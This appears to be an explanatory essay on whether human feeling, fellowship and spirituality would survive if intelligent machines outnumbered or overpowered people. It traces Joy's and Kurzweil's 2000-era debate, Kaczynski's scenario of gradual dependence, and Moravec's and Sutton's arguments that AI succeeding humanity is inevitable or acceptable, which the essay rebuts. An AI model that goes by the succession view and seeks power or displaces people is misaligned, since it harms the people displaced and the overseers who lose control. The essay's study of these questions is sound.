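# Whether human emotional, spiritual and social nature would survive as a minority among intelligent machines

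## Bill Joy's argument that human nature might not survive among machines

If machines come to think better than people do, humans could one day live as a minority among them. Since the late 1990s, technologists, philosophers and theologians have argued over whether people would survive in that position, along with their feelings, friendships and religions. Two Americans shaped the debate. Around 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that a world built on machines would not suit human beings, that they might not survive in it, and that moving human minds into machines would not preserve what makes people human. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered that people will merge with their machines and keep their human nature.

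Human nature here means people's emotional life (feelings and attachment), their social life (bonds with other people and reliance on them) and their spiritual life (religion and the search for meaning). A substrate is the physical material in which a mind runs, such as brain tissue or computer chips. Minority can mean either a group that machines outnumber or a group that holds less power than machines do. A group can be outnumbered and still hold more power, as in British India, where a few thousand officials governed hundreds of millions of people.

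"Survival" is also ambiguous, and much of the disagreement comes from people using the word in different senses. Survival of people means that biological human beings continue to exist. Survival of a way of life means that they also keep their communities, customs and some say over their future. Survival of traits means that human feeling, fellowship and spirituality persist, perhaps in beings that are no longer biological. A well-fed population with no influence over anything would count as survival of people but not of a way of life. A civilization of affectionate, prayerful software would count as survival of traits, even after the last biological human had died.

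### From a hotel bar to Stanford

Joy was an odd person to raise the alarm, since he was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, the principal designer of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and a lead developer of the programming language Java. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar after both had spoken at Telecosm, a technology conference. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studied consciousness. Kurzweil said that technology would improve faster and faster and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this couldn't happen, because robots couldn't be conscious.

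Joy had heard such talk before and had dismissed it as science fiction. This time it came from Kurzweil, whose record he respected and who had invented the first reading machine for the blind. Kurzweil gave him part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and reading it convinced Joy that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. Joy raised his concern with Danny Hillis, who had co-founded the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. He was not comforted when Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them.

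Joy gave a short version of his case to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, which the Academy later printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). The full essay was the cover article of *Wired* magazine in April 2000. On April 1, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy and Kurzweil together at Stanford University with seven other speakers, including himself, under the title "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" About 1,000 people came, according to Salon's *Killjoy* (2000). Two books from 1999, one by Kurzweil and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, prompted the event. According to the organizers' summary, which appears in the Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, both men predicted that computers would overtake people "intellectually and spiritually" and become deeply emotive as well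 as creative.

In *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, posted on the website Slashdot, the attendee csy reports that Hofstadter admitted he had invited no serious doubters of machine intelligence to the panel. Joy shared the panel's belief that computing would keep advancing, but concluded that because the technology would work, society had to "avoid the democratization of evil." In a second attendee's account, the Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), Joy worried that silicon systems would process vast amounts of information with no base of values to guide them. Late in the day Kurzweil read out a spoof press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. Half an hour later he conceded that some caution was probably wise.

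The two men met again on a panel at Washington National Cathedral in November 2001, and a few weeks later in a recorded discussion, the Hoover Institution's *FUTURE SHOCK* (2001).

### The argument in five steps

Much of Joy's *Wired* essay is about engineered plagues and runaway nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). He did not number the steps of his argument about intelligent machines and human nature, but it goes roughly as follows.

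1. Machines will be able to match people by about 2030. Joy argues for this, up to a point. He had expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to run into physical limits around 2010. Then a physicist friend told him that circuits made of single molecules had become practical, and he concluded that the pace could hold for another thirty years. By 2030 computers would be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. (A doubling every eighteen months gives twenty doublings in thirty years, and 2^20 is a little over a million.) All of this concerns computing power. For the further claim that enough power brings intelligence, he leaned on Kurzweil and Moravec.

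2. Intelligent robots will copy and improve themselves. This is an assertion. Once one intelligent robot exists, Joy writes, "it is only a small step to a robot species." He has some analogies to hand, such as messages that replicate out of control on computer networks and a short protein fragment that can catalyze its own copying. A robot factory run by robots is a much bigger thing than either.

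3. Stronger rivals displace weaker species. Joy borrows this from Moravec, who had compared humans to the South American mammals that northern species replaced, and who had added that robot industries would price people out of food and land. Joy quotes the passage at length, calls it a textbook dystopia and offers no evidence of his own for it.

4. The machine world is a medium to which humans are not adapted. Joy mostly implies this. He thought it arrogant to suppose that engineers could design a "post-biological world" that would still suit creatures like us, given how much trouble they have making simple software reliable.

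5. A person moved into that medium would soon cease to be human. In the essay this is an assertion with a rhetorical question in front of it. In an interview from the same year Joy supplied a reason.

Joy writes only briefly about the last step, in which we download ourselves into our technology. He asks, "what are the chances that we will thereafter be ourselves or even human?" He thinks it far likelier that a robotic existence would not resemble human life in any sense we understand, and that the robots would in no sense be our children. He gives no reason for this, so the passage offers no argument against the view that a mind is a pattern that could run on chips as well as on brain cells.

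Joy gives his reason in *An Interview with Bill Joy* (Walker, *Wild Duck Review*, 2000). He calls it fanciful to expect an improved, silicon-based human that is anything like us. If people create silicon life and then let evolution take its course, he says, "it won't be human for long." His doubt in the essay is different. There he questions whether the being in the machine would still be you after the transfer. In the interview, he could accept that the first silicon humans were fully human and still expect their descendants not to be, because whatever made them human evolved to suit bodies they no longer have.

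The evolutionary version of Joy's argument is the better one, but it applies only where there is copying, variation and competition. A population of software minds that multiply and compete for computing time would meet all three conditions. A single person who moved into a machine, made no copies and faced no rivals would not, so Joy's reasoning gives that person no cause for worry. The danger therefore depends largely on whether anyone keeps the competition in check, which is more a political question than a technical one. Joy did not oppose longer life as such. In the same interview, he allows that people might extend their lives substantially in their existing bodies.

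Together, Joy's last three steps imply that human beings are not the natural life form in a machine substrate and might not last there as a minority. In his picture, people would be both outnumbered and weaker, because the robots would multiply faster and compete better.

Moravec had told the Stanford audience that machine successors would be a higher form of evolution, and that humanity should be proud to bring them about even if it ceased to exist as a result. When Salon asked Joy about this, he replied that humans "haven't been subject to Darwinism for a long time." Human evolution, he said, is now cultural. Societies have decided not to let people starve in the streets, so they pay for safety nets that a purely competitive order would never produce. This is a good answer to Moravec, but it also weakens step 3 in Joy's own argument, because if people can choose to suspend competition among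 themselves, they might also suspend it between themselves and machines. I think Joy would accept that, since the essay's closing pages present displacement as what happens if nobody chooses.

### The passage by Theodore Kaczynski

A long quotation about dependence on machines troubled Joy more than anything else in Kurzweil's book. Readers learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote it. Kaczynski's mail bombs killed three people over seventeen years and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, the computer scientist David Gelernter. Joy calls Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but writes that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

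Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people can. Then either the machines make their own decisions, or some humans keep control of them. In the first case, people let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions turn out better, without anyone seizing power or handing it over. Society grows more complicated until the decisions that keep it running are beyond human understanding. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide," so the machines are in effective control.

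In the second case, a small elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might kill the rest. A gentler one might lower the birth rate until they die out. Or it might look after them, giving everyone food, health and a wholesome hobby, and treating anyone dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought life would be so purposeless that the elite would have to engineer people's minds to remove any wish to control their lives. He wrote that these people might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

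This argument is separate from the five steps and in some ways stronger. It doesn't depend on a robot species or on uploading (copying the working structure of a brain into a computer). Searle's objection doesn't apply to it, because a machine does not have to be conscious to make better decisions about a power grid. People now call this kind of slide gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans lose influence step by step as economies, states and cultures stop needing them. The argument also concerns a different kind of survival, since the human animals in the kindest version of Kaczynski's future are alive and comfortable but have lost their way of life.

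Kaczynski's argument has gaps. He gives no example of a society that drifted into irreversible dependence in this way, and his two scenarios omit the possibility that the broad public keeps control through ordinary politics. He also treats every delegated decision as permanent. People sometimes take decisions back from systems that have served them badly, though this gets harder as fewer people remember how to do the work.

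### What Joy wanted to keep, and relinquishment

Joy objected to Kurzweil's future partly because he thought it aimed at the wrong thing. He took his terms from the French writer Jacques Attali, who describes four utopias that people have pursued: Eternity, Liberty, Equality and Fraternity. In Fraternity, which rests on altruism, each person's happiness depends on the happiness of others. Joy says this "crystallized" his problem with Kurzweil's dream, which he saw as a technological route to Eternity. He prefers Fraternity, and he cites the Dalai Lama's view that neither material progress nor the power that comes with knowledge makes people happy. Near the end of the essay he recalls a scene in the film *Manhattan* where Woody Allen's character lists the things that make life worth living, finishing with the face of the woman he loves. Joy writes that each of us has such precious things,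 and "as we care for them we locate the essence of our ..."

Joy was more tentative about the spiritual side of human nature than about feeling and fellowship. He had told the American Academy that new technology was forcing people to decide what they are to become just when their ties to the sacred had weakened, which he blamed on the quarrel between religion and science and on Western materialism. He thought people should base the choice on spiritual, artistic and ethical values, since science offers possibilities but no useful limits. According to an attendee's notes on the Washington panel, *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century* (2002), his example of hubris was a man who wanted to find the part of us that makes us believe in God, in order to decide whether to keep it. The example shows more clearly than anything in the essay what Joy feared about redesigning people, which is that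 an engineer could choose to leave out a trait that evolved over a very long time. Joy did not describe himself as a religious person, according to Scheinin (2001) in *Guiding Science*, a newspaper report on a forum at Grace Cathedral in San Francisco.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge in order to stop developing technologies that are too dangerous. He rejected the alternatives because defensive shields would be as dangerous as the things they guarded against, and flight into space would leave most people behind. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to give up biological weapons without preconditions. Treaties on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) later built on that decision. He admitted that relinquishing the new technologies would be harder to enforce because companies rather than armies were developing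 them. Inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories and computer networks, and scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and the courage to blow the whistle.

Hardly anyone on the panels agreed with Joy. Craig Kaplan's notes on the Stanford meeting, in the Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), record Moravec saying that technology so easy to develop could not be relinquished, and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle saying that bad actors would get it anyway and that it could save lives. Merkle wanted research to find out whether nanotechnology favored attack or defense. When Joy asked him the same question about biological weapons, Merkle said he wasn't sure. At Grace Cathedral, Scheinin reports, Joy accepted that he might forgo a gene therapy that could save a child from cancer, if the research behind it put society at risk. The roboticist Manuela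 Veloso told him, "You shut Sun and I will close my laboratory," but he did not shut Sun. By 2006, when Huang interviewed him for *How much do we need to know?* (2006), Joy was calling for limits on access to information and technologies that could put unprecedented power into malign hands, a very different goal from stopping a robot species.

### Early objections

Several of Joy's peers thought he had gone wrong at step 1. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, argued in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) that faster chips would not by themselves make machines smarter: "If you move your arms faster you won't get brighter." He saw no technology on the research horizon that would. He also thought that people are bad at foreseeing what an invention will do. The builders of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, for example, wanted to save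 money on computers. If engineers can't predict how their work will be used, they can't tell in advance which work to forbid.

John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that breed solutions by variation and selection), made a more technical case at Stanford. According to csy's account, he said that progress in software had not followed Moore's law. His example was the board game Go, which has vastly more possible positions than chess. Each row and column added to the board multiplies that number again, so the problem can grow faster than computer speed, even when speed grows exponentially. He expected machine intelligence to come eventually, but not by 2100. He added that forecasts thirty years ahead had always failed unless a strong theory supported them, and that there was no such theory of intelligence. John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher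 at Berkeley, were equally doubtful. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they judged computer science about as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old.

Kurzweil (2001), in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, replied that machines were already getting smarter, and gave the example of a recent conversation he had with a German speaker through a program that translated their speech as they talked. He added that a technology can be dangerous without coming close to human-level intelligence, since computer viruses are stupid but copy themselves very well. Dertouzos answered that nobody had grounds to say whether machine intelligence would arrive.

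As of late 2026, the doubters have turned out to be wrong on most of this. A computer program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. AI systems now hold open-ended conversations, often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Joy's date of about 2030 looks far better than Holland's expectation of a wait beyond 2100. The doubters were right that speed alone was not enough. The Go program won because it had learned from games which moves deserved attention, and today's systems also depend on new ways of learning from very large amounts of data. Step 2 is only partly in sight. AI does a growing share of the research that goes into its successors, but the robot species, machines that build further machines without people, does not exist. This progress also doesn't settle whether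 a machine can feel anything.

Brown and Duguid's main objection still applies when machines are capable, because it is about people. They wrote that Joy could see the juggernaut clearly but could not see any controls. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a small nuclear reactor in every home, but protesters, regulators, worried neighbors of damaged plants and treaty negotiators slowed the industry to a crawl. The same seemed to be happening to genetically modified food, where consumer boycotts and protests had put large companies on the defensive within a year. Thomas Malthus and H. G. Wells had predicted disasters that did not come, partly because their warnings moved people to act.

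Joy's distinction between the old technologies and the new partly answers this objection. A nuclear reactor needs rare materials and a large site, both of which governments can regulate. In his interview with Salon, he said the things that make control harder now include the speed of change, self-replication, irreversible actions, commercial ownership and cheap access. Later events have also supported some of the objection's examples better than others. Nuclear power did stall for decades in much of the West, but the area planted with genetically modified crops grew to several times what it was in 2000.

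Joy was closer to Brown and Duguid than the titles of their articles suggest. Relinquishment is a form of social control, so Joy can hardly have thought control impossible, and Brown and Duguid (2001) granted in *Don't Count Society Out* that self-replication posed a profound challenge. They disagreed about time. Joy made this point most clearly in Walker's interview, where he said that technology was evolving about a thousand times faster than culture and that the institutions through which a society makes collective decisions did not move at that speed. The figure is a guess, but if the gap is anywhere near that size, past successes at steering slower technologies don't tell us much.

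Brown and Duguid also said that robots' greatest handicap is their lack of a social existence, since living among other people shapes how humans speak, learn and think. They meant this as reassurance that robots would not be rivals. But if it is true, it supports Joy's argument about downloading, because a person moved into a machine world would leave behind the human company that had made them who they were. Anne Foerst, a theologian who had worked with the robot builders at MIT, made a similar argument at the Washington panel. According to the account in *Technology and Ethics in the 21st Century*, she said that human thinking depends on having a body and that bodies are a means to community, so nobody can download their intelligence and remain human without a body.

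Another critic of Step 3, *Wired* editor Kevin Kelly, spoke at Stanford. In *Spiritual Robots* (Kelly, 2000), he argued that one species very rarely replaces another, that a newcomer usually inserts itself among the species already there, and that extinctions mostly come from comets or internal troubles. He expected millions of kinds of machine mind, each doing some of the things that people do, and he answered the question in the symposium's title with "no way." He offered no data for the claim about extinctions and did not address the many species that humans have driven out. His argument does show that Moravec's story about South America was one reading of natural history among others.

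Dertouzos questioned whether technology changes human nature at all. In his answer to Kurzweil, he wrote that people's basic needs had stayed the same for thousands of years, and that rapid technical change had not altered love, hate, spirituality or the making and breaking of relationships. This is hard to fault as history, but it concerns only people who used external tools and kept the same kind of brain. Joy and Kurzweil were arguing about tools that go inside the person, or that the person moves into, and that history does not cover them.

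## Ray Kurzweil's answer that humans will merge with machines

Kurzweil agreed with Joy that machines would overtake the unaided human brain within about thirty years. He didn't think this would leave people as a weak minority, because he expected them to merge with machines, adding the same machine intelligence to their own brains until nobody could tell the two apart. If everyone did so, there would be no separate group of people for Joy to worry about. But Kurzweil never forecast that everyone would merge, and in his 1999 book he described the people who wouldn't.

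### How the merger would work

*The 21st Century* (Kurzweil, 2001), the text of a November 2000 talk, starts with computing power. Kurzweil had plotted 49 computers, beginning with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census, and found exponential growth across five successive kinds of hardware. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, transistors took over. He expected three-dimensional molecular circuits to take over in the same way once flat chips reached their limits. He argued that growth is exponential because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next one faster. The doubling time had also fallen, from three years early in the twentieth century to about one year by 2000, and he attributed this to the growing resources devoted to computing. He calls this pattern the law of accelerating returns.

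He also held that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. With smooth doubling, the total is only about 14,800 years. His figure comes out right if each decade is counted entirely at the speed it reaches at its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460. A bigger weakness is that progress has no agreed unit, so the rate depends on which inventions Kurzweil counts.

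Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In an interview for *Forbes* and *Nightline*, he told Malone (1999) that a thousand-dollar computer would match this by about 2019, and that machines would need another ten years to use that power as flexibly as people do.

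Kurzweil wanted engineers to turn computing power into intelligence by copying the brain's methods. He thought billions of microscopic robots, or nanobots, would travel through the brain's capillaries, pass close to every neuron and record its connections, supplying all the raw data by 2030. A working model of human hearing encouraged him because it needed a hundred to a thousand times less computation than his estimate for the neurons it simulated.

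Nanobots would serve as a brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. Two nanobots exchanging wireless signals could act as an extra connection between brain cells. Adding one connection to the brain's hundred trillion would have no noticeable effect. Adding another hundred trillion would make a minor difference, and more could be added after that.

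The last step in Kurzweil's argument is that non-biological intelligence will outgrow biological intelligence. He estimates that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations a second and will still do so in 2100. Non-biological computing had less than a millionth of that capacity in 2000, but by his estimate it was growing fast enough to draw level before 2030 and be trillions of times larger by the end of the century. In a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, he said that the non-biological portion of our intelligence "will predominate."

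In Kurzweil's account, there is still a human minority inside each person's head, where brain tissue does a vanishing share of the thinking. Whether such a person still has human feelings depends almost entirely on what the artificial part is like. Kurzweil's case therefore relies heavily on engineers modeling that part on human brains, which he expects will make it human in character.

AI has not developed that way so far. The systems that now hold conversations and prove theorems learned mainly from human writing and other human data, not from brain scans. They have absorbed much of what people say about love and grief, but nobody built them by copying the brain circuits that produce those feelings. Kurzweil could reply that writing also carries human nature, but that is a weaker guarantee than the one he gave in 2000.

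### The dates, from 1999 to 2026

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 engineers would have perfected direct pathways into the brain, and that implants for perception, memory and reasoning would be coming into use. He gave no year for the merger itself but described it as far advanced in 2099. His second book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), tied the merger to 2045. "Singularity" is Kurzweil's name for a change so deep that nobody can see past it. In the WNYC interview, he explained it as a billionfold increase in the combined intelligence of humans and machines. Joy endorsed *The Singularity Is Near*, calling it "a clear call for a continuing dialogue" about the concerns that such technologies raise.

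Kurzweil said in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* in 2013 that devices the size of blood cells would link the brain to the cloud in the 2030s. He kept to his main dates when he published *The Singularity Is Nearer* in 2024. He told Science Friday that by 2029, and probably sooner, AI would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. He also said the singularity would still come in 2045. ZME Science reports that he expects people to have raised their intelligence a millionfold by then, perhaps with nanobots in their capillaries. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* quotes him as saying that in the 2040s and 2050s, "we will rebuild our bodies and brains."

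| Statement | Machines match people | Devices inside the brain | Merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | 2029 | By 2029 | Far advanced by 2099 |
| *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and WNYC Studios | 2029 | 2030s | 2045 |
| Fortune (2013) | No date | 2030s | No date |
| *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) and interviews | 2029 | By 2045 | 2045 |

Kurzweil's predicted date for capable machines looks about right, but his original date for implants does not, because with three years left almost nobody has a brain implant except for a medical reason. He is still working to connect brains to machines. In September 2026, Fortune's *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (2026) reported that he was joining Subsense, a four-year-old company that wants to build a brain interface from nanoparticles that people would inhale through the nose. "Ultimately,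 we want to merge [the smartphone] with the brain," he said, without giving a date.

Whether merging answers Joy's worry depends partly on when the implants arrive. In Kurzweil's plan, people gain extra capacity at about the time they need it. If powerful machines arrive decades before the implants, everyone will spend those decades unmodified, including people who would gladly have merged.

### The minority in Kurzweil's own forecast

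Kurzweil wrote his chapter on 2099 partly as a plain forecast and partly as a conversation between himself in 1999 and Molly, a woman who by 2099 lives as software and has merged with George, once her computer assistant. Some of the conversation is comic, but the most important claims also appear in the forecast.

Kurzweil writes that software-based humans vastly outnumber those who still think with biological neurons, and that implants are ubiquitous even among the biological ones. The few without implants are called MOSHs (Mostly Original Substrate Humans). He gives no count of them, but Molly remarks that they are "not that easy to find anymore." The census now counts computation instead of people, because merged minds have no clear boundaries. The total is 10^55 calculations a second, excluding quantum computing, against about 10^16 for a MOSH brain. Ten billion MOSHs would therefore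 account for about one part in 10^29 of that total.

MOSHs have legal protection under "grandfather legislation", which Kurzweil's glossary defines as law that protects their rights and acknowledges the roots of the century's newer beings. Molly says that her kind have a lot of respect for MOSHs, then adds that the law requires it. Kurzweil doesn't list these rights, so it's unclear whether MOSHs can vote or veto anything. He does write that society has settled the basic rights of machine-based intelligence.

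Their social standing is low. People without implants, he writes, are "unable to meaningfully participate in dialogues" with people who have them. Molly says that no one doing serious work is a MOSH. Her contemporaries compose some music that a MOSH could follow, much as a composer today might write for old instruments, but playing it to a MOSH is a new idea to her. After hearing a good talk by a leader of the group committed to staying unmodified, she concludes that the speaker must secretly have an implant.

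In the chapter on 2029, machines are the ones at a legal disadvantage, whereas by 2099 biological humans need a special law. George has invented something and needs Molly to hold the patent because the law does not recognize him. Human judges are officially in charge of the courts, but virtual magistrates make most of the decisions because the cases have become too complicated. Kurzweil adds that people realize they can no longer disengage from their dependence on machine intelligence. This is close to the slide into dependence that Kaczynski described, but Kurzweil presents it as ordinary progress.

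Biological people therefore still exist in the forecast as Joy's minority, both outnumbered and weaker. Human traits also persist in Molly, who writes music to stay close to her children and thinks that the spiritual feelings she can switch on are "not real spirituality." But something edits those traits. She has a recurring dream of millions of empty buildings that ends in dread, and then the feeling vanishes and she can't think about it. Kurzweil suggests that the cause is an "antidepression algorithm." She also isn't allowed to end her life, because regulations require at least three backup copies of every mind, one of them in official hands. The chapter contains almost nothing about how MOSHs live, and the only one in it besides Kurzweil himself is the speaker whom Molly suspects of cheating.

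### Kurzweil's reply to Joy

After the November 2000 talk, a graduate student accused Kurzweil of advocating the gradual extinction of the human race and its replacement by technology. Kurzweil answered that people would adopt each device for good reasons, one step at a time, and that the result "is still the human civilization." He expected richer art, music and emotional expression. On this view, humans would not face a rival species, because the machines are products of human culture and people would build them into their own bodies.

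When the student asked why humans should not stay in control, Kurzweil said that they were in control, and then that he was predicting this future more than advocating it. Those two answers are in tension. People can control each small purchase without anyone controlling where the purchases lead. For example, commuters can each make a sensible decision to buy a car and together fill the road. His appeal to human origins is also weaker than it sounds, because something that comes out of a civilization can still displace the people in it.

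Joy doubted that anyone would remain human after moving into a machine. Kurzweil replied that engineers would copy emotion too, since recognizing it and responding well is "the most complex, richest, deepest, most subtle thing that we do." But he promised emotion "at least as a behavior," and held that no test could show whether a machine feels anything, so his reply leaves open whether the copied emotions would be felt. He predicted that people would come to believe that machines have feelings anyway, partly because the machines would get angry with anyone who didn't.

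He also described a girl who stayed conscious during brain surgery. When the surgeons stimulated one spot, she found everything hilarious, including the surgeons. Kurzweil took this to mean that nanobots could one day trigger emotions and let people share them. It also means that whoever ran the equipment could affect a merged person's feelings. He had joked about this possibility in 1999. When Molly complains of feeling that someone is touching her, he suggests that a worker from the implant company is testing the equipment remotely.

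David Gelernter agreed that emotion was important but doubted that a mind could be moved to other hardware. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports his argument that software can run on many computers, while one person's mind cannot run on another person's brain. He was right about existing brains, but Kurzweil proposed building new hardware to fit a particular mind, which Gelernter's example does not rule out.

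Kurzweil and Joy agreed about the dangers more than their labels of optimist and pessimist suggested. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) wrote that he shared Joy's fear of self-replicating technology and had helped alert Joy to it. He often ended up defending Joy on panels. When a Nobel laureate at Harvard said that self-replicating nanotechnology was a hundred years off, Kurzweil replied that this was a fair estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the rate would not stay the same.

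He objected to relinquishing whole fields of technology. He argued that thousands of unrelated efforts to make things smaller all lead to nanotechnology, so a government could not stop it by closing one project. Abandoning biotechnology would mean canceling treatments for people with cancer. Bans would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people, such as terrorists, would continue it. He did accept "fine-grained" relinquishment. For example, nanotechnologists could agree never to build devices able to replicate in the natural environment, or could make every replicator fetch its instructions from a secure central server. The record of computer viruses gave him hope, because he estimated that their harm was less than a thousandth of the benefit of computers and networks.

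These are reasonable arguments about plagues and nanobots, but they hardly address Joy's argument about human nature. Kurzweil mentions superior robots only once in the article, to ask who can say that they would stay friendly to "mere humans." The comparison with viruses doesn't help either, since virus writers have never been far cleverer than the engineers who defend against them. A few months later, in *Response to Fortune Editors’ Invitational*, Kurzweil (2001) conceded that machines able to design their own successors might run away, "not clearly under the control of biological humanity." The word "biological" leaves room for merged humans to keep control, but gives no such assurance to people who have not merged.

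Michael Dertouzos objected instead that exponential change stops when it reaches people. In his exchange with Kurzweil, he asked whether word processors had led anyone to write better than Socrates or Lao Tzu. Kurzweil agrees that biological human thinking isn't speeding up, since he puts it at a constant 10^26 calculations a second, and concludes that people will have to change that part of themselves. But Dertouzos also held that people are fully human only when they use reason together with their physical, emotional and spiritual sides. By that standard, an implant that multiplied a person's reasoning a millionfold and left those other sides unchanged would make the person less human.

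### What happens to those who decline

Kurzweil describes merging as something people will choose. Malone objected that many would refuse on religious or ethical grounds, creating a permanent divide. The other guest, the computing historian Kip Crosby, expected most of the world's population to keep ordinary bodies because they could not afford anything else. Kurzweil's answer to Malone was mostly about cost. He said prices would keep falling until upgrading everyone was trivially cheap, perhaps by 2089. On objections of principle, he said that few people minded implants for Parkinson's disease or deafness, and that it was a small step from there to enhancing everybody. But that step is exactly what opponents of enhancement object to. His prediction that few would refuse also leaves open what would happen to those who did.

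In Kurzweil's 1999 scenario for 2099, nobody forces the MOSHs (Mostly Original Substrate Humans) to merge with machines, but each person who merges makes it harder for the next one to refuse. Those who refuse lose access to serious work, most art and any real conversation with the majority. Smartphones already create a milder form of this pressure. No law requires people to own one, but banks, employers and friends increasingly assume that everyone does. Kurzweil made the general point in *Promise and Peril*, where he wrote that giving up technological advancement would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations." If that holds for individuals, merging is voluntary only in the limited sense that nobody forces them to do it.

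Pressure of this kind differs from the pressure to learn to read, though a defender could use literacy to argue that it is normal. People who never learn to read also miss a great deal, and few would call the spread of literacy an injustice to them. But reading leaves a person the same kind of creature, and those who can't read share a society, and usually a family, with those who can. The MOSHs depend on the goodwill of minds incomparably more powerful than theirs. Kurzweil protects them only with a reverence for the past and a law that the merged majority could presumably repeal.

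Kurzweil ends the book's conversation with several questions that Molly does not answer, including "What about babies and children?" A minority lasts only if it raises another generation, and the children of MOSHs would have to accept their parents' isolation when the alternative was cheap and nearly everyone else had taken it.

### The view that machines may replace us

Hans Moravec took a third position, that machines might well replace humans and that this was acceptable. He had told the Stanford audience to be proud of such successors. According to a transcript of his talk on organism.earth, he attributed people's apprehension largely to fear of change, and quoted the Russian space pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who said that Earth is the cradle of mankind "but we can't live in the cradle forever." He thought the new technologies were too easy to develop to be stopped, and that companies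 had every reason to pursue them because a company that makes a process slightly better grows at its competitors' expense.

Raj Reddy, who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, doubted this. He told the gathering covered by Scientific American that society would not invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Companies have since invested far more than that in AI, though mostly in software, so Moravec judged the incentives better.

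Moravec's route also differs from Kurzweil's because it doesn't require copying a brain. He expected robots to develop in four generations over thirty or forty years. The first, about as capable as a lizard, would run fixed programs. The second, at the level of a mouse, would learn from good and bad results. The third would rehearse its actions in a simulation of the world that included people's feelings, and the fourth would reason. Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) had described the machines of the near future as "literal-minded slaves." His later robots would take account of human feelings because upsetting a person would count against them in training. They would learn this consideration while serving people, and he did not explain in the talk why it would last once they no longer served anyone.

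Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued more directly in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for the handover to AI rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he reasoned that no single authority speaks for humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will in time gain the most resources and power. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He said people can choose to see these successors as their offspring and take pride in them.

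The main objection is that none of this makes the outcome good. Sutton's premises are about who will end up with power, and an agent can be very good at gaining power without caring about anything people value, or without feeling anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a society of technological marvels with nobody conscious in it, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Parents can usually count on their children to feel love and pain much as they do, because the children inherit the same kind of body and grow up in their care, but engineers have no comparable assurance about AI. If the successors did have rich emotional lives, that would answer Bostrom's worry, but they would still have displaced people who had not agreed to it.

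## South American mammals after the land bridge: does a stronger rival always replace a weaker one?

Joy's claim that stronger rivals displace weaker species rests mainly on one example from Moravec's 1999 book *Robot*. Joy quotes Moravec's statement that biological species "almost never survive encounters with superior competitors." Moravec says that ten million years ago the isthmus of Panama was under the sea and South America was full of marsupials (mammals that mostly raise their young in a pouch), including pouched equivalents of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus rose, placental mammals, which carry their young longer in the womb, came down from the north. In his account, they had slightly better metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems, and they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He thought superior robots would do the same to humans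 in a completely free market by pricing them out.

South American mammals did fare badly in this event, which paleontologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange. But Moravec has the speed wrong by a factor of hundreds, and competition may not have been the main cause. He also misdescribes the animals, many of which were placentals, including the native hoofed plant-eaters, sloths, armadillos and anteaters. The monkeys and the relatives of the guinea pig descended from placentals that had crossed from Africa more than 30 million years ago. The continent's mammalian predators and many of its small animals were marsupials or their close kin.

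### The bridge and the animals that crossed it

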